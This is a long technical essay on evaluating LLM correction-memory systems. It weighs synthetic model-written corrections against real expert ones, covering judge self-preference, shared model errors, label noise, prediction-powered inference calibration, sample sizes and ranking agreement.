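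In the study, kappa was 0.81 on 94 planted errors and 0.24 on 63 real complaints. A planted error has a known fix, but a user who writes "that's wrong" gives the grader nothing to check the revision against. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore treat the check on real complaints as an approximation. Random mistakes in the check would make the 19-point gain look smaller than it was. But Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint before grading, and it may have passed revisions that visibly responded to the complaint without getting the answer right, which would make the gain look larger.

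### One model family in several roles

When Gemini 3 Flash did the revising, Gemini models also planted the errors, wrote the simulated feedback and graded the result. Feedback also improved results for Qwen and, in a smaller test, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (from 48.5% to 54.7%), so the benefit isn't limited to Gemini. But when one model family fills every role, the grader may score text that resembles its own too highly, and it may make the same mistakes as the feedback model.

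Several recent studies have measured how much language models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicians had not finished their own review, so the study can't show which rankings were medically sounder.

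A judge may also favour answers from models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge graded its own answers, yet each of four open-weight families got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Adjusting for human verdicts on the answers did not reduce the effect.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the closest parallel to synthetic corrections, a setup in which one model's text shapes the system that a related model later grades. The researchers trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. When they compared the GPT-4o and Gemini versions of Mistral-7B, each judge's win rate for the model trained on its own text was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates. The effect was close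 to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A feedback memory doesn't train the system, but it puts the feedback model's wording in the prompt, and the system may repeat it.

Other evidence suggests that favouritism is a minor problem for short factual answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a research survey, describes self-preference as real but small, uneven and mostly a matter of style. In one study it cites, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another found no self-preference when the prompts concerned facts in retrieved documents. Where answers can be checked, strong judges often prefer their own because those answers are correct. PatchRAG's evaluation scored two of its benchmarks by exact match, which involves no judgement of style.

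Shared mistakes are the more serious risk, because they don't depend on style. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. The key overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers got no credit on questions the judge had got wrong. Any grader that relied on the bulletin would likewise mark the engineer's "three months" wrong.

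Adding more models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is really worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the formula is

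effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.391 on the main dataset, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time.

One safeguard, used in *CoEval* (2026), is to exclude any judge from the same family as the model being scored. This removes family favouritism but not shared errors, which barely fell when Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families. Gorbett's team also offers a way to find some shared errors without labels. The evaluator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models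 accept the same false claim and reject the true one.

### Random noise and expert error

Experts make mistakes too, and a realistic simulation should include their mistakes. An easy way to do this is to corrupt a random share of the corrections. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows both how manageable that kind of noise is and what it leaves out. A small model sorted each bank customer's message into one of ten options and was then told only whether its choice was right, much as a support system might learn from whether anyone later corrected a ticket's routing.

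Yuan simulated these outcomes from the benchmark's labels and, in some runs, flipped each one with probability *f*. The chance of a positive report is then

P(reported right) = f + (1 − 2f) · P(actually right)

With *f* = 0.2, a right choice gets a positive report 80% of the time and a wrong choice 20% of the time. The noise makes differences smaller but keeps their order, and anyone who knows *f* can calculate the true probability. The model started at 85.1% accuracy and reached 92.9% with clean feedback. With 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes flipped, it still reached 92.3%, 90.7% and 88.8%, in one run for each rate. But training had to be stopped early. When it ran to the end with 30% flipped, the model memorised the false reports and its accuracy fell to 73.4%.

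As Yuan acknowledges, real feedback is "delayed and biased towards some errors", and nobody knows its error rate in advance. Yuan does not measure these differences, but a simple calculation shows why they matter. Suppose three engineers are each wrong about 10% of inspection intervals, and a memory stores the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of intervals. If they all make the same errors because they learned from the same outdated manual, the majority is wrong on 10%. PatchRAG's tolerance of randomly corrupted answers is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a mistake shared by a whole department.

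Engineers also notice some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose an assistant gives 50 absurd answers, such as "twelve years", and 50 plausible wrong ones, such as "twelve months". If engineers notice and correct 90% of the absurd answers and 20% of the plausible ones, they correct 55 errors, and 40 of the 45 that remain are plausible. A simulation that corrected 55 errors at random would leave about equal numbers of each kind, so it would understate how many plausible errors remain for a technician to act on.

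Expert corrections can also come late. An engineer may discover a wrong interval only when a valve fails its next test, months after the assistant gave the answer. Correction lag doesn't include those months, because it starts when the system receives the correction. Synthetic pairs are ready before the first question, so an evaluation that uses them omits the period in which people rely on the wrong answer.

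### When the label is wrong

A benchmark can also mark an expert's correct answer as wrong. Suppose an annotator labelled the riverside question "six months" after reading the bulletin. The assistant would score 0 if the engineer's correction led it to answer "three months", and 1 if GPT-4's correction led it to answer "six months". An assistant that had found the bulletin would have scored 1 without any correction, so the evaluation would show the engineer's advice as making the answer worse.

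In Yuan's audit, two AI judges, Claude and GPT-Astra, examined 50 random test questions from the banking benchmark. Claude flagged 12% of the labels and GPT-Astra flagged 14%, mostly as ambiguous. Each judged only two labels plainly wrong. Yuan also cites an earlier study by Ying and Thomas that flagged about 11% of the whole dataset. On a second benchmark, which sorts messages by emotion, the judges flagged 32% and 40% of the labels but found none plainly wrong. Many of those labels followed an unstated convention of going by the emotion words in a message.

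The judges also examined 100 banking questions on which two differently trained models had both disagreed with the label. They found problems with 66% and 62% of those labels, so such disagreement is a useful sign of where to look for mistakes. The percentages are rough, however, because no person took part in the audit and AI judges may agree with other models for the wrong reasons.

Even a few wrong labels can reverse a comparison between an expert and a feedback model. Suppose 4 labels in 100 are wrong. An expert who is always right matches the other 96. A feedback model that gives the same 4 wrong answers and gets 97% of the other 96 questions right matches about 97 labels. It scores higher than the expert, although it answers only about 93 of the 100 questions correctly. To prevent this, a second specialist could review every case where an expert's correction and the label disagree,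 without knowing which is which, before anyone computes a score.

### When a model-written correction may be enough

Bang and colleagues could reply that a capable model can adequately correct answers to the questions in their experiment because the supplied evidence contains the right answers. This is probably true for many such questions. In the planted-error experiment, Gemini had exact information about the changes it had made, and its one- or two-sentence messages helped Qwen fix many more of the errors. A model with the relevant knowledge can usually write a useful correction, although the feedback about the insurance case in *Feedback Friction* shows that such a model can also explain a correct answer wrongly.

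The reply holds only if the passage is current, contains the whole answer and applies to the case in question. The model must also read the passage correctly, which a specialist can check on a sample. Answering later questions must require the fact, not the reason behind it. The label must be right, and the scoring must not depend on a grader that shares the feedback model's mistakes.

Public benchmarks tend to meet the condition about passages because their makers select or mark passages that contain the answers, so they include few questions like the riverside one. A firm's own questions come with no such selection, and the feedback model can't reliably detect when the answer is missing, because nothing in the bulletin indicates that one site does things differently. Someone who knows the work has to make that judgement. For example, a specialist could take a set of real corrections and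 mark those whose content appears nowhere in the firm's documents. The share marked would estimate how much of the experts' contribution a feedback model working from those documents is likely to miss.

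## Calibrating synthetic corrections against a small sample of real ones

An evaluator can mark which real corrections go beyond the firm's documents to see what a feedback model would miss. To measure how much those omissions change the system's score, the evaluator can give real corrections to one copy of the system and synthetic corrections to another, then ask both the same questions. A comparison on about a hundred questions is affordable, and the evaluator can use it to adjust the result of a much larger synthetic evaluation.

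### A paired comparison

Two studies of customer-service agents did something similar with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their comparison of people and simulators with three separate groups of people, to check that no finding depended on one group. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people from four countries on 18 retail tasks. For corrections that a system stores and reuses, the procedure could be:

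1. Decide whose corrections the synthetic ones stand for, such as those of the firm's safety engineers.
2. Draw a random sample of the assistant's actual wrong answers.
3. For each one, get a correction from an engineer and another from the feedback model, without showing either the other's.
4. Make identical copies of the assistant. Give one the real correction, one the synthetic correction and one nothing.
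5. Ask every copy the same later questions and score the answers.

The result applies only to the kind of expert who took part. Corrections from three senior engineers can't show what a newly trained technician would write.

Someone with the relevant knowledge has to check a random sample of all the assistant's answers to find the wrong ones, because complaints cover only the errors that users noticed. The engineer should then see each wrong answer as she would at work, and be free to say nothing. If she lets the error pass, the "real" copy gets no correction, as in practice. She shouldn't see the later questions, or she may write a correction that happens to answer them. The feedback model should work as it does in the large evaluation, including any unfair advantage it has there, because the comparison has to measure that advantage.

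With a feedback memory, the evaluator can add one correction to a fresh copy, ask the question that goes with it, and start again. A method that retrains would need a training run for every correction, so it's more practical to apply corrections in batches and treat each batch as a single observation. The large evaluation has to add corrections the same way, since a memory with one new item may behave differently from a memory with 2,000.

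People who score the answers should not know which copy wrote each one, because someone who believes in expert feedback may be more generous to the copy that received it. A program that computes exact match does not have this bias. Before people score the answers, the evaluator should shuffle them and remove phrases like "according to the engineer". Scorers who prefer polished writing may still favour one copy because of its style.

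The evaluator also needs near misses, such as questions about type A boilers, because the two kinds of correction may do equally well on type B questions while one causes more errors on type A questions. The near misses need their own score, because mixing 900 unaffected questions with 100 affected ones would shrink a 10-point gap on the affected questions to one point overall.

### Adjusting the large evaluation

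Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions of them. They applied it to problems in fields such as astronomy and genomics, and its formula for an average comes from survey sampling. Here, the trusted measurement R is 1 if the system answers a question correctly after a real correction and 0 otherwise. The prediction S is the same score after a synthetic correction. With N questions that have only synthetic corrections and n other questions that have both, the estimate of the system's score with real corrections is

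estimate = (average of S on the N questions) + (average of R − S on the n questions)

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(R − S)/n

and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × √variance.

Suppose synthetic corrections yield 62% on 2,000 questions. On 100 other questions, the results are:

| | Right after real correction | Wrong after real correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after synthetic correction | 46 | 15 | 61 |
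| Wrong after synthetic correction | 5 | 34 | 39 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The real corrections did 10 points worse, so the adjusted estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%. R − S is −1 on 15 questions, +1 on 5 and 0 on the other 80, which gives it a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The half-width of the interval is then

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/2,000 + 0.19/100) = 0.088

or 8.8 points. The 100 real corrections alone would give 51%, plus or minus 9.8 points.

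The adjusted interval, 43% to 61%, is only slightly narrower, but the adjustment also removes a serious error. Without it, the evaluator would report 62% plus or minus 2.1 points, a range that looks precise but lies entirely above the 51% that real corrections achieved.

The method works no matter how inaccurate the predictions are, but both sets of questions must be independent random draws from the same population. If the 100 paired questions all came from one site, the 10-point adjustment would describe only that site. Even with proper sampling, the adjustment is an average and may not fit a particular kind of question. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would have appeared anyway, because the researchers chose tasks that the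 agent had failed in all five simulated runs. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so an evaluator who cares about hard questions should sample enough of them to calibrate them separately.

The feedback model must also be independent of the paired questions. An evaluator who rewrites its prompt until the synthetic corrections match those 100 real ones will underestimate the gap between synthetic and real corrections on other questions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the predictor and to draw conclusions makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The simple solution is to tune the prompt on other corrections. For cases where the predictor has to learn from the same small labelled sample, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a version of the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, and found it consistently more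 powerful than reserving part of the sample for training.

The adjusted estimate describes what real corrections achieve, which includes the effect of any mistake that the experts share.

### Why thousands of synthetic corrections add so little

Unlimited synthetic questions would reduce the half-width in the example only from 8.8 points to 8.5. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how often the two kinds of correction lead to different results in the 100 pairs.

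If the real and synthetic corrections disagree more often, the synthetic questions can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the averages on the 100 questions are still 61% and 51%, but only the synthetic correction succeeds on 30 questions and only the real one on 20. The variance of R − S rises to 0.49 and the half-width to 13.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the real corrections alone. In this case, whether the synthetic correction worked barely predicts whether the real one did, so the adjustment mostly adds noise.

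*PPI++* (2023) corrects this flaw by giving the predictions a weight λ, which the evaluator estimates from the data:

estimate = (average of R on the n questions) + λ × (average of S on the N questions − average of S on the n questions)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the synthetic results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the best weight as Cov(R, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]. In the first example this is about 0.60, and the estimate becomes 51.6% plus or minus 7.9 points. In the second example the best weight is almost exactly zero, so the margin of error returns to the 9.8 points from the real corrections. When both scores can only be right or wrong, no other way of using them does better in large samples.

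Chen and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb for when predictions far outnumber real measurements. The number of real measurements needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and measurements (not the square of the score R). The correlation in the first example is 0.61, so R² is 0.37 and the reduction is at most 37%.

Savings in practice have often been smaller. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined human ratings of summaries and answers with automatic scores in much the same way, and reduced the cost by only 7% to 13%. They showed that halving the cost requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between automatic scores and human ratings, even if human ratings contain no noise. For one question-answering system, the correlation was 0.31. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024),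 in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a model judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can save more than half of the real labels. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. Both studies concern grading, but the same arithmetic applies to corrections.

### How many real corrections are enough

To estimate the average difference between real and synthetic corrections to within a half-width h, the evaluator needs

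n = 1.96² × Var(R − S) / h²

pairs. With the variance of 0.19 from the first example and a half-width of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.19 / 0.0025, or about 292. With only 100 pairs the half-width is 8.5 points, so synthetic corrections could be inflating the score by as little as 1.5 points or as much as 18.5.

Estimating the score itself to within 5 points takes about 384 real corrections if they are used alone. Adding 2,000 synthetic questions reduces this to about 357 with the original method, or 258 with the best weight. The evaluator won't know the variance in advance, but a pilot of 30 to 50 pairs would give a rough estimate of it.

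All these figures assume one expert per question and one question per correction. Different experts may correct the same answer differently, which adds to the variance. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, had 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same AI tutor. In 35.3% of the pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. If k experts each write a correction for every question, and the evaluator averages the results, the variance of the average difference becomes

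(V_questions + V_experts/k) / n

where V_questions is the variance between questions and V_experts is the variance between experts on the same question. Suppose the 0.19 consists of 0.10 from questions and 0.09 from experts. With three experts per question, the evaluator needs 200 questions instead of 292, but 600 corrections. If the experts' time is the main cost, it is better to cover more questions with one expert each. Some questions still need two or more experts, since otherwise the evaluator can't tell how much the experts differ.

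Several questions about the same correction provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If an evaluator asks five reworded questions after each correction, the system will tend to get all five right or all five wrong. With m questions per correction and a correlation c between their results, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. For m = 5 and c = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the evaluator needs 876 questions instead of 292. Those 876 questions require only 176 corrections, so rewording still saves some expert time. But an evaluator who asks five questions about each of 100 corrections and treats the 500 results as independent will calculate a half-width of 3.8 points, when the correct half-width is 6.6.

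*evalci* (2026), a program for comparing evaluation results, cites evidence that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and grouped questions. The standard error can also be estimated by simulation, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. Corrections by the same engineer or about the same document can also form groups. An evaluator who gets 100 corrections from four engineers can judge how engineers vary from only four people, so it's better to ask twenty engineers for five each.

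### Tests of whether a model can replace annotators

Researchers who use language models to label data have a similar problem and have developed formal tests for it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators.

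Suppose three engineers label 100 questions, and the test compares the model with the first engineer by how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees better on 5 questions, she agrees better on 10, and they tie on 85. Her lead is 5 percentage points, or 0.05, but the test allows the model a handicap ε because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model "wins" against this engineer if her lead is significantly below ε, as it is here for 0.2. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for making several comparisons. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model passed on colour but the models performed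 poorly on shape.

In many projects, different people label different items, so *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws a random panel of labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panels falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, even with the best prompt for each.

Passing either test would not show that a model's corrections work like an expert's. If the engineer and GPT-4 both answered "six months" to all 100 questions in the worked example, GPT-4 would pass easily. Their corrections could still have different effects on the 20 questions, because the system may use a neat question-answer pair and ignore a blunt remark. Shepard's results show how large such differences can be. Calderon and colleagues' test can also compare free text by its similarity to what other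 people wrote, but similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar effect. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues checked the timing and content of simulated corrections separately from later performance.

The tests are also one-sided: they check only whether a model labels worse than people, since labeling better is acceptable. But a synthetic correction that helps more than a real one is a fault, so an evaluator should set a margin in both directions and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. The margin also has to be much smaller than 0.2, because a 20-point tolerance on the system's score would exceed PatchRAG's gain on each of its three benchmarks.

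### Whether the ranking of methods survives

An evaluation that compares methods may not need accurate scores if it puts the methods in the right order. Similar averages don't guarantee that. In this invented example, the average over the three methods is 54% with both kinds of correction, but the order is reversed:

| Method | Synthetic corrections | Real corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Copies stored answers | 58% | 50% |
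| Retrains on corrections | 54% | 54% |
| Interprets free-text comments | 50% | 58% |

Much smaller shifts can reverse a close result. In the PatchRAG study, RAFT led golden-only training by 1.2 points, so their order would reverse if RAFT's score fell by one point and golden-only training's rose by one. An adjustment calculated for one method therefore can't simply be applied to another.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. With three methods there are only three pairs, and a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of perfect agreement. Bang and colleagues compare three methods before and after feedback, so even a τ of 1 in a repeat of their study with real corrections would be weak evidence that synthetic corrections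 preserve rankings in general.

Research on search engines has more data because many teams submit systems to the same competitions. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that models often agree poorly with people on whether a document is relevant, with a kappa of at most 0.45 in one comparison. Even so, the models rank systems much as people do, with τ typically above 0.85. This can happen because individual errors can average out when they affect all systems equally.

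The agreement is weaker among the best systems, where it matters most. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) describes a competition in which τ was 0.85 for the top 60 systems but 0.51 for the top 20, and the winner under automatic assessment came fifth under human assessment. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found systems that dropped by up to 50 places and many "significant" differences that human judgments did not support. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including some obviously weak systems can also produce a high τ.

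Simulated users show a similar pattern. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems with a τ of 0.66 against human assessment, and did well where the systems clearly differed in quality. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), simulators whose clicks were more like real users' tended to rank systems better, but the correlation was 0.43 across two datasets, so realistic behaviour is only a partial guide to correct rankings.

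The ranking from real people is uncertain. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants both rated and ranked four models, and their two orderings agreed with a τ of only 0.57. An evaluator could split the experts into two groups and check how well their rankings agree before attributing a mismatch to the feedback model. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) takes its reference ranking from real users' reactions, but the same model labels both the real and the simulated reactions, so that model's errors could make the rankings look more alike.

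To compare two methods, the evaluator can directly calibrate the difference between their scores. The evaluator runs each paired question four times, once for each combination of method and correction. The earlier formulas then apply, with the difference between the two methods on each question in place of R and S. Chen and colleagues show that the saving depends on how well the synthetic difference predicts the real one. The correlation between these differences can be low even if the synthetic scores predict the real ones well for each method separately.

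If two methods give different results on 30% of questions and one leads by 5 points, measuring that lead to within 5 points takes about 457 questions with real corrections when no synthetic ones are used. With 100 questions, the margin of error is 10.7 points. A sample of that size could confirm a lead of 11 points or more, but not the 1.2-point difference between RAFT and golden-only training.
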